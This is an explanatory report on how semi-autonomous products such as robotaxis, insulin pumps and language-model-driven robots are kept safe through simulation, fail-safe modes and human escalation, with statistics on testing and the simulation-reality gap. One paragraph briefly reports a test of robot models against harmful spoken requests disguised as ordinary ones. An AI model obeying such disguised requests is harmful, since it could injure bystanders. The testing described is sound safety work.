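# Simulation, fail-safe modes and human escalation in semi-autonomous AI products

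## Semi-autonomous products and the three safeguards

A semi-autonomous product is a physical device that can choose and carry out actions without a person's approval for each one, but relies on a human in some cases. Examples include robotaxis (self-driving taxis), automated insulin pumps and some mobile robots. These are all embedded products, meaning they are controlled by built-in computers, but most embedded products have far less freedom. For example, a washing machine runs the programme its owner picked, and a parking camera only shows a picture.

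Manufacturers rely on three safeguards to keep semi-autonomous products from hurting people. They test the product in simulation before release, running its software against a computer model of the world. They give it a fail-safe mode, a restricted way of operating or a full stop that it enters when it cannot safely continue normally. They also design it to escalate, which means passing a decision to a human.

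### Acting without approval

Researchers now often call software that acts on its own "agentic AI". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI with persistent objectives that perceives its environment, plans over several steps and acts through tools or actuators, under explicit human oversight. An actuator is any part that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, a brake or a valve. The survey covers systems that run on large language models, but its definition also fits a robotaxi well and an insulin pump adequately.

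Qi and colleagues observe that human oversight of such systems is increasingly intermittent. Cruise control also changes a car's speed without the driver's approval, but the driver watches the road the whole time, whereas quite possibly nobody is watching when a robotaxi makes a mistake. Autonomy also varies by function within a device. Many insulin pumps adjust the background flow of insulin automatically but still need the wearer to enter the carbohydrates in a meal.

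### Why AI in a device differs from AI on a screen

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. Because each action changes what the sensors pick up next, an early error can cause later ones. Someone reading a chatbot's bad answer may notice the error or ignore the advice, but a robotaxi turns without anyone first reviewing its decision.

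Many physical actions are also hard to undo. Insulin from a pump can't be removed once it is under the skin, and it keeps lowering blood sugar for hours. The wearer can only counter it, usually by eating sugar. The difference from software is one of degree, since a program can permanently delete a file and a robot can often retrieve a box from the wrong shelf, but the worst outcomes with a physical device are injuries.

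Products also differ in how quickly they must respond. Rüb and Gerhards (2026), in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, note that control loops and safety reactions often need a response within milliseconds, whereas a round trip to a remote data centre takes 100 to 500 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels between 1.4 and 7 metres in that time, which is one reason why a robotaxi carries the computers that steer and brake it. A pump can usually wait minutes for a decision, while a robot that pours coffee has about a second to notice that the cup is full. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a current planning model identified the right moment in this kind of task with 91.3% accuracy, and that its estimates were off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for many chores, but a robot that stops pouring a second late may overfill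 the cup.

The network may also be missing altogether. The small chips that run most devices typically have less than 512 kilobytes of working memory, far too little for a language model, so a cheap device that needs sophisticated reasoning has to rely on a remote computer. Rüb and Gerhards therefore propose that the device itself keep a simple, predictable fallback for when the connection drops. They assessed this design by analysis, not measurement, but the problem is general. A lost connection can cut off a remote planner and a remote human helper at once, leaving the device with only its onboard capabilities.

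### Three running examples

A robotaxi's software combines data from cameras and other sensors, predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do, and chooses a path and speed many times a second. The passenger chooses only the destination. The car's usual fallback is to slow down, pull over if it can, and stop in a stable state called the minimal risk condition. When the software cannot interpret a scene, such as a street half blocked by a delivery van, the car contacts a worker at the operating company. The worker normally gives remote assistance, which means offering advice or answering a question while the car keeps control of its motion.

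An automated insulin pump decides how much background insulin to deliver. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and a control program estimates where the level is heading and then raises, lowers or pauses the flow. Some of these programs are fairly conventional control algorithms, and whether to call them AI is partly a matter of taste, but they adjust the dose without a person approving each change. If the sensor signal disappears, a typical pump returns to a fixed rate that the wearer and a clinician set in advance. No remote operator monitors the pump, so the wearer, or a parent if the wearer is a child, has to answer its alarms, and that person is often asleep when one sounds at night.

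The third example is a mobile robot that uses a language model to plan its tasks. Given a command such as "clear the table", the model decides which steps to take and in what order, and a separate controller moves the joints. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* divides the work this way, with one model for planning and another that converts camera images and words into motor commands. A lighter version of the second model runs on the robot. Anthropic's findings support this division. Its Claude language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

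The robot's fallback may be to freeze, hold its pose, or put down what it is carrying. Rüb and Gerhards add an AI-free check of every action before it reaches the motors, so that a bad plan cannot, for instance, swing an arm beyond safe limits. This is a form of runtime monitor, a component that checks the AI during use and can trigger a fallback. Depending on where the robot is used, its questions may be answered by a worker on the factory floor, the owner of the house or an operator at the manufacturer, and these people differ greatly in what they know about robots.

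### What robots could do in late 2026

The third kind of product is changing fastest. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

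The overall score is a poor guide to which jobs a buyer should hand over, because success varied sharply between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

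Results on real hardware show a similar spread. Google DeepMind tried its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that an Apollo 2 humanoid from the robot maker Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted, so it is unclear how reliable the figure is. If the rate is per bracket, a robot that handles 500 brackets in a shift would get about 20 wrong, and someone would have to catch each error.

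The same model did less well on some laboratory tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero on both the lid and sweeping tasks.

The field is progressing quickly. The benchmarking company Playground tracks the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best available system completes at least 80% of the time. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that this share rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026, after rising from 17% to 25% in the year before that. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robot control. Robots are still slow, however, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

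These figures all measure how often a robot finishes its task, not how dangerous its failures are. Standing still and dropping a kettle count equally as failures. A product with a modest success rate can be quite safe if it fails by stopping and asking, while even a product that succeeds 96% of the time can be dangerous if its failures include hitting someone on the head.

A robot that takes spoken instructions also has a risk that a pump does not, because anyone within earshot may try to talk it into something dangerous. Google DeepMind has published a test of this, with hundreds of harmful requests that look like ordinary ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, 凤凰网科技 reported, against 82% for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. Argon's score does not apply to the robot arms in the factory, which a different model moved.

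### The operational design domain

A product's performance depends heavily on the conditions in which it operates. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, including places, weather, speeds and users, in which the manufacturer means the product to act on its own. The term comes from automated driving, where a domain might cover certain streets of one city, up to a certain speed, in any weather except snow. Medical regulators use other terms, but an insulin pump's labelling also sets limits by naming the ages and types of insulin for which the manufacturer has evidence.

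A recent robot test shows why the limits matter. LocoManiLab is a test framework with 234 tasks in kitchens, bathrooms and other household spaces. Its developers used it to test twelve control models on the same type of humanoid that Artificial Analysis simulated. 刘 (2026) reported in *联合宇树！中国电信孵化的具身公司，打造了一套人形机器人新考题* that one model, XR-1, succeeded 80.2% of the time on tasks it had met before, 25.2% on new tasks and 8.2% in new scenes. A robot with those success rates would be a passable helper in a familiar kitchen but nearly useless in an unfamiliar one.

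Detecting that a device is about to leave its domain is harder than specifying the domain. A robotaxi can compare its position with a map and stop before crossing the boundary. But fog thickens gradually, which makes that limit harder to detect, and a pump has no direct way to detect that someone else is wearing it. Leaving the domain is a common trigger for a fail-safe mode or escalation, and both can come too late if the device misjudges whether it is still inside.

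### The safeguards over a product's life

The safeguards apply at different points in a product's life. The table gives a typical order, though teams go back and forth between stages.

| Stage | Simulation | Fail-safe mode | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The team lists dangerous situations to simulate | It lists failures that need a fallback | It lists decisions to leave to a person |
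| Design | Engineers build the simulator and its scenarios | They choose the modes and what triggers them | They choose when the device asks, whom, and what that person sees |
| Simulation | Main period of use | Engineers fake faults, such as a dead sensor | They test when the device asks, with scripted answers |
| Field trial | Engineers compare predictions with real behaviour | They test it on real hardware, with staff close by | They test it with real people and real networks |
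| Release | Results inform the decision to release | In use from the first day | In use, with someone to answer |
| Monitoring | Incidents become new scenarios | Logs show how often it starts, and why | Logs show waiting times and wrong answers |
| Update | Engineers rerun old and new scenarios | They retest every trigger the update touches | They retrain the people who answer |
| Withdrawal | Engineers check what happens when support ends | The device needs a safe last state | Someone answers until the last device is off |

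A known problem with insulin pumps shows how the three safeguards depend on the hazard analysis. A person who sleeps on their glucose sensor can compress the tissue around it, which lowers the reading even though their blood sugar has not fallen. A pump that relies on that reading will pause insulin unnecessarily. If the hazard analysis includes this case, engineers can feed false low readings to simulated patients and see how far their blood sugar rises. They can then limit the length of a pause as a fallback and add an alarm to wake the wearer, who can check with a finger-prick test. They can measure how often the problem occurs from clinical trials and, later, from the logs of pumps in use. If the hazard analysis omits the case, the simulation will probably never include it, and the pump may also lack the time limit and the alarm.

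Simulation depends on whether the manufacturer found the danger beforehand, a fail-safe mode on whether the device can limit the harm alone, and escalation on whether a person can supply the information, judgement or authority that the device lacks. The three safeguards are not fully independent, because a strong one can make up for a weak one, at least for a while. For example, a pump that falls back to a tolerable fixed rate gives its wearer time to wake up.

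### Why most of the public evidence comes from robotaxis

Robotaxis fail in public, where a car that stops in the wrong place blocks traffic and bystanders film it. In the United States, companies that run automated cars must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, which publishes the data, and some also release their own safety statistics. The fleets cover enough distance for rare events to occur.

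Less evidence is available on pumps and robots. American regulators collect and publish reports of harm involving insulin pumps, but it is often impossible to tell from a single report whether the control program, a kinked tube or a missed meal entry was at fault. Companies choose what to release from factory trials of robots. For consumer goods, *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025), from the British product safety regulator OPSS, found only limited evidence of physical harm from AI, but held that such harm is possible in theory. Accidents may be rare, or people may seldom report them. The finding also predates the robots of late 2026.

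Applying lessons from robotaxis to other products requires some care. A robotaxi can usually stop without hurting anyone, and it can reach paid on-call staff over a mobile network that covers most of its city. An insulin pump cannot stop for long without harming its wearer, and a household robot may have only a child to ask for help.

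## What simulation can show before release

In a simulated test, a computer model of the world generates the signals that the product's sensors would produce, the product's software responds, and the model calculates what happens next. Engineers can repeat a simulated emergency as often as they like, change one detail at a time and run thousands of copies at once, without endangering anyone. How much they learn depends largely on which parts of the test are real rather than simulated and how they choose the situations.

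### What is real in each kind of test

In software-in-the-loop testing, the product's software runs on ordinary computers and drives a simulated car or doses a simulated patient. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers feed simulated sensor signals to the physical computer that will go into the product. This is usually slower, because the physical computer runs in real time, but it can expose faults that depend on the hardware, such as a braking command that arrives late because the processor is overloaded. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, also describes vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a real car drives among virtual traffic.

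Replay starts from a recording of a real trip. In the simplest version, engineers feed the recorded sensor data to new software and look at its decisions. This test is open-loop, meaning that the software's decisions don't affect the data it receives next. If the new software brakes for a cyclist, the recording carries on as though the car had not slowed down. A closed-loop test moves the simulated car as the software commands. The other road users then have to react as well, because a van that only repeats its recorded path would drive through a car that brakes earlier than the original did. Replay is also useful because one trip can yield both a real measurement and a simulated one (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Sim2Val*).

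Closed-loop replay also needs camera images from viewpoints that no camera recorded, and learned models can supply them. Some reconstruct a recorded street and render it from a new angle. Others generate new images, for example by turning a sunny street into a rainy one. Lambertenghi and colleagues count all such images as synthetic, even when the model learned from real recordings. A generated wet road may look convincing to a person but still differ from what a real camera would record.

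| Test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The product's software | Its computer, sensors, body and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the computer it runs on | Sensor signals, body and surroundings |
| Replay | The software and the recorded data | Anything that departs from the recording |
| Learned world | The software | Sensor data from a model trained on recordings |
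| Closed-course trial | The whole product, on a private site | Usually only the hazard, such as a dummy pedestrian |
| Supervised field trial | The whole product, its users and its surroundings | Nothing |

The last two rows are physical tests. On a closed course, staff stage a hazard and observe how the product responds. In a supervised field trial, the product operates in its intended setting while a trained person stands ready to take over. Insulin pumps go through similar stages, first in a clinic with staff nearby and then at home.

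Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" don't specify exactly which components are real, so two companies can report results under the same label after testing quite different things. One may have connected only the main computer, while the other also connected the brakes and steering.

### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario describes the surroundings, the conditions, and what everyone involved does over time. Engineers can build scenarios from recorded incidents. For example, they can reconstruct a crash from driving logs or a police report, check whether the current software avoids it, and then vary the speeds and distances. These scenarios are realistic almost by definition, but they only cover the kinds of incidents that have already happened and been recorded.

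Hazard analysis can, at least in principle, supply the remaining scenarios to simulate, because it also covers dangers that have never occurred. For insulin systems, the review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* suggests simulating missing sensor data, large calibration errors, lost communication, unannounced meals and wrong carbohydrate counts. Many of these would be unethical to try on a person.

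Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, who developed a widely used simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, simulated an extreme failure in which an insulin pump jams at its maximum rate and empties its whole reservoir into the wearer (*In Silico Preclinical Trials*, 2009). The reservoir held 300 units, more than six days' supply for their average simulated adult, and the pump delivered 150 units an hour. A simulated patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from a stable blood sugar of 110 mg/dl to 70 mg/dl, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, in 37.5 minutes, while one with low sensitivity took over two hours. Designers can use such results to work out how quickly an alarm has to sound and a person has to respond.

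A third approach is to search for failures automatically. Engineers describe a situation with a few adjustable numbers, such as the gap when another car cuts in, its speed and how hard it then brakes. They score each run by how close it came to a crash, often using the shortest time to collision. A search program runs a batch of cases, keeps the worst, alters them slightly and runs them again. This can find dangerous combinations that nobody thought of, but also crashes that no driver could have avoided, so engineers have to restrict the search to plausible behaviour.

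Scenarios must also cover the variety of users. Cobelli (2022), another developer of the diabetes simulator, describes how it was used to support the case for the Dexcom G5 glucose sensor, which American regulators approved in 2016 for choosing insulin doses without a finger-prick check. The simulation combined 200 physiologies with 100 patterns of behaviour, which included alarm settings and how often the wearer tested their blood. Adults and children together made 40,000 combinations.

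One run per scenario is often too few. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same starting point with random disturbances, and it collided 44 times. At that rate, a team that ran the scenario once would have a 96% chance of seeing no collision, and a team that ran it twenty times would still have about a 41% chance.

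### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a product fails with probability p in each independent trial. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons for any n above 30. At n = 30 it gives 10%, while the exact answer is 9.5%. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of nearly 3%.

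Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in a report for RAND, an American research organisation. RAND took human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. The engineering article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the report's best-known result, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. The 3/n formula reproduces it:

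3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. In 2016, Paddock told Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million miles. Driving that far without a death could rule out only death rates above roughly 210 times the human rate.

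The 275 million miles assumes that no one dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound on the death rate with one failure is about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of showing that it is below a limit, would take roughly 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study. RAND's benchmark was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show a rate below it.

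All of these figures assume that the car and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post on a system-safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's defence of RAND's argument, in which he states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is hard to meet when software changes every few weeks. Strictly, each new version needs its own evidence, although engineers can reasonably carry some over when a change is small.

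Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need new ways to demonstrate safety. Simulation was attractive because it is inexpensive, repeatable and quick to rerun after an update. Road fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, but miles driven after release come too late to inform the original release decision.

Driving 275 million simulated miles without a death puts an upper limit on the death rate only in the simulator. How well that limit applies on real roads depends on the reality gap, the difference between how a product behaves in simulation and in the world.

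### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Waiting for rare failures to turn up in simulation wastes computing time. If a car collides in one merge out of 100,000, nearly all of that time goes to merges without a collision. Importance sampling instead simulates dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real driving, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for the difference.

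Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) the probability with which the engineers choose to simulate it. Let I(x) equal 1 if the product fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Engineers weight each failure by f/q, the situation's probability in real use divided by its probability in simulation. If they simulate a situation a thousand times more often than it really happens, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, provided that q is above zero for every situation in which the product could fail.

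For example, suppose that one merge in 10,000 is dangerously close, and that the car collides in a tenth of those and in no others. The true rate is then one collision in 100,000 merges. If an engineer makes half of 1,000 simulated merges dangerously close, about 50 will end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. Its standard error is about 14% of the rate. Simulating merges in their natural proportions would take more than five million runs to reach the same precision.

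Engineers can run fewer simulations this way only if they know where the danger is. A single unexpected collision in an ordinary merge would have a weight of about 2 and would multiply the estimate by 200. An estimate that rests on one or two heavily weighted failures is almost useless. Worse, if the engineers had simulated too few ordinary merges to see any such collision, the estimate would look precise but be far too low.

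The method also requires f, the real frequency of each situation. If drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the engineers believe, the estimated collision rate will be ten times too low, and more simulation will not reveal the error. Companies can estimate f for common manoeuvres from driving logs, but they may have only a handful of examples of very rare ones.

### Getting more from each real test

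Importance sampling works entirely inside the simulator. Sim2Val, which Luo and colleagues developed at Nvidia, Harvard and Stanford, instead uses simulation to improve an estimate from real tests. It requires n paired tests, each with a real result F and a simulated result G for the same situation, plus k further situations that exist only in simulation. Its estimate of average real performance is:

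μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

The paired tests show how real results differ from simulated ones, and the extra simulations show whether the paired situations were unusually easy or hard. If a car keeps a larger distance from other vehicles in the paired simulations than in the extra ones, the real tests were probably relatively easy too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The factor β controls the size of this correction.

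A constant error in the simulator does no harm. If every simulated distance is two metres too long, the excess appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels out. What matters is whether real and simulated results rise and fall together, which the correlation ρ measures. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F)

Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n. As k grows without limit, k/(k + n) approaches 1, so the variance falls to (1 − ρ²) of that value. At a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 36%, which makes each real test worth about 2.8 tests without simulation. At 0.3 it falls only to 91% and each real test is worth about 1.1, so a mediocre simulator adds very little, however many times a company runs it.

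Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle at intersections, using 138 paired tests and 781 extra simulations. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 tests to reach the same precision. The number of simulations limited the gain. With unlimited simulations and the same correlation, each paired test would have been worth about 100 real tests, instead of nearly 6.

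In contrast, simulation barely predicted how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. Across 200 real tests and matching simulations, the correlation was just 0.07, and adding 400 further simulations cut the variance by only about 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used up 50 of the paired tests, and the variance still fell by only about 6%. Luo and colleagues equate their best result with 38% more real tests. That figure appears to overlook the pairs used for training. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is equivalent to running about 6% more of them.

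Sim2Val doesn't solve RAND's problem, because it estimates averages. If nobody dies in any of the paired tests, F is always zero and there is no correlation to measure. A company can instead estimate something more common, such as the average closest distance, but a car with a large average distance may still have a few serious near misses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that developers must also measure the extremes and target known failures. Their formulas also assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, but test teams often favour interesting or dangerous situations.

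### A simulator that replaced animal trials

The clearest case of a regulator accepting simulation in place of a physical test is in diabetes treatment. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of the algorithms that control insulin pumps. That April it allowed a human trial to proceed based only on simulated tests.

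The simulator models how glucose and insulin move through the body. After a meal, carbohydrate passes through the stomach and gut and enters the blood as glucose. The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, while other tissues use more as insulin rises. The liver releases glucose, but less when glucose and insulin are already high. The kidneys remove some glucose when its level is very high. Insulin from the pump takes time to move from under the skin into the blood. The original model has 26 adjustable parameters, and a virtual patient is one set of values for them. There are 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

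Kovatchev and colleagues also modelled three glucose sensors and two pumps. A simulated sensor lags behind blood glucose, may be badly calibrated, and has errors that carry over from one reading to the next. A controller can average out independent errors, but several falsely low readings in a row can lead it to withhold insulin. The software is fast enough for very broad testing. According to *Diabetes Technology*, it simulates a day of automated control in under two seconds, so simulating a day for all 300 patients, one after another, would take no more than ten minutes.

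To check the model, the developers compared how strongly insulin acted in virtual and real patients. They also tested whether the simulator could reproduce glucose traces from a study of children and from adults whose blood sugar researchers had deliberately lowered. Finally, they compared simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors on 28 patients and found no significant difference. This was reasonable early evidence, though finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that the errors match.

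The virtual patients represent people with type 1 diabetes, but researchers fitted the underlying model to 204 healthy people (Visentin, 2016, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*). Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, report that good data on how the parameters vary existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers therefore kept that variation and shifted some averages, for example by making children more sensitive to insulin.

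The FDA accepted the simulator only for certain preclinical experiments, a narrower role than some later descriptions suggest. Kovatchev and colleagues stressed that simulation was "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials", and thought it premature to call the simulator FDA-approved. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* still describes it that way. The paper tests its controller, which learns by trial and error, on 20 virtual patients from an open-source version of the simulator. That is a sensible early test, but the original simulator has 300 virtual patients.

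The simulator replaced animal trials, which are small and can't represent the range of people who will wear a pump. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large virtual population would probably represent that range better. This seems right, but it is easier than predicting what will happen to a particular patient. The review *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* says that after 2008 nobody used animals to design these algorithms. However, *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* describes a more recent animal experiment and argues that no set of simulated scenarios can include every disturbance a device will meet.

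*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that once human trials began, real patients had low blood sugar much more often than the virtual ones. Underestimating low blood sugar is the dangerous error for an insulin pump, since too much insulin can kill within hours. In 2013, Dalla Man and colleagues revised the model so that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below normal, and the body releases glucagon, a hormone that raises it again. They also discarded virtual patients with implausible physiology. The 2014 study compared this version with 96 after-meal records from 24 real patients and found that it reproduced the frequency of low blood sugar well.

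Both versions still represented a single meal. The review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same food produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, which isn't true of real people. Visentin tested the model on 47 patients over 23-hour sessions, and it fitted their records only when insulin sensitivity and food absorption could change during the day. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes the next version, which added changing insulin sensitivity and the rise in glucose that many people have around dawn. These changes extended the simulator to a full day, ten years after the FDA first accepted it.

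Low blood sugar remains hard to simulate. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* used a related method, which replays a real patient's data under a different treatment, to reproduce a randomised trial. For one type of automated control, the simulated patients spent 84.9% of their time in the target range and the real patients spent 84.3%, which was close enough to count as equivalent. The simulated and real results for time below the range were not close enough to pass the same test.

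Another gap is exercise, which can lower blood sugar quickly. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that UVA/Padova doesn't model physical activity, and uses a different simulator that other researchers built from the records of 20 patients. A pump team that wants to know what happens when the wearer goes for a run needs a simulator that includes exercise, or has to test on people.

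## Why simulated results may not hold in the field

A simulated result can mislead because the simulator models a situation wrongly (poor fidelity) or because the tests never include that situation (poor coverage). People often confuse these faults, but they need different fixes. Engineers improve fidelity by comparing the simulator with real measurements and correcting it, and they improve coverage by finding the missing situation and adding it to the tests.

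Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake 16 metres from a pedestrian. Engineers have set the simulator to slow the car by 7 m/s every second, so it stops after 13.8 metres. The real street is more slippery than they thought, and the car slows by only 5 m/s every second. It would need 19.3 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Repeating the simulation, even a million times, would not reveal the error, because the car would stop in time in every run that used the wrong grip.

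Suppose the engineers correct the grip, but none of their scenarios includes a person lying in the road. If the car encounters one on one trip in 10,000 and fails to stop in a tenth of those cases, it will hit someone on ten trips in a million. A million simulated trips without a collision would put the upper bound on the collision rate at three in a million, which is below the real rate because the bound covers only the situations in the test set. Running ten million trips would lower the bound further without making the car safer.

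Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey of driving studies also concludes that repetition reduces random error but can't correct a shared modelling error or supply a condition that the testers left out. The two faults can occur together. In the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, for example, engineers would have to extend the model before they could add the missing exercise scenarios.

### How often the verdict changes

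Engineers may trust a product that passes in simulation but fails in use if the simulator is easier than real conditions. A simulator that is harder than real conditions produces false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that the product doesn't have. The most direct way to count both kinds of error is to run the same tests in simulation and in the field.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a full-size self-driving car, first in simulation and then at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The team built a virtual copy of the site's streets from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In their scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and then walked on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating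 and how long they paused, and sorted the simulated runs into safe and unsafe. The team then repeated selected cases on the real track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy at least once. More than a third of the simulated alarms were therefore false. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, which means about one in 15 was not. The samples may have been very small, since these percentages equal five in eight and 14 in 15. The team also picked cases to represent different kinds of behaviour, so the figures don't carry over to ordinary driving. Still, track time is expensive, and simulation is a good way to choose what to test first because most of the cases it flagged were dangerous on the track.

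### Sensors

Part of the gap comes from the signals a simulator feeds to the software. A lidar, for example, measures distances by timing reflected laser light. *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that simplified simulators ignore how reflective a material is and the angle at which the beam strikes it, although both affect which points the lidar records.

To isolate this problem, Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, recorded the GPS position of every vehicle on a real race track. They then replayed the same movements in a virtual copy of the track, with a sensor model configured to match the real lidar. Any remaining difference between the real and simulated data should come mostly from the sensor signals and the virtual scenery, not from the traffic. They compared only the positions of the lidar points, because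 they had not validated the simulated signal strength.

Recordings can't show how a sensor error changes the driving. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), an earlier study that shares two authors with the survey, examined this using a small model car on indoor tracks. It tested two kinds of driving software. The modular system had separate programs to detect obstacles from depth measurements, plan a path and steer. The end-to-end system was a single neural network, trained on 50 real laps, that turned camera images directly into driving commands.

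The researchers ran the same courses with the real car, in simulation, and in two hybrid setups. In both hybrids, the real car moved around the room, but one used fully simulated sensor data and the other inserted virtual objects into real sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. On the easy course, with obstacles on straight sections, every run succeeded. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

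| Failed runs | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end system, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

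Simulated tests overestimated the modular system's performance on the hard course. When the researchers bypassed its obstacle detector and gave the planner the exact position of each obstacle, the real and simulated cars both completed all eight runs, so the earlier real-world failures came from perception. The end-to-end system, by contrast, failed on the hard course only when it received simulated images. In the new room, its real-world failures probably came from an unfamiliar background that the simulation didn't reproduce well.

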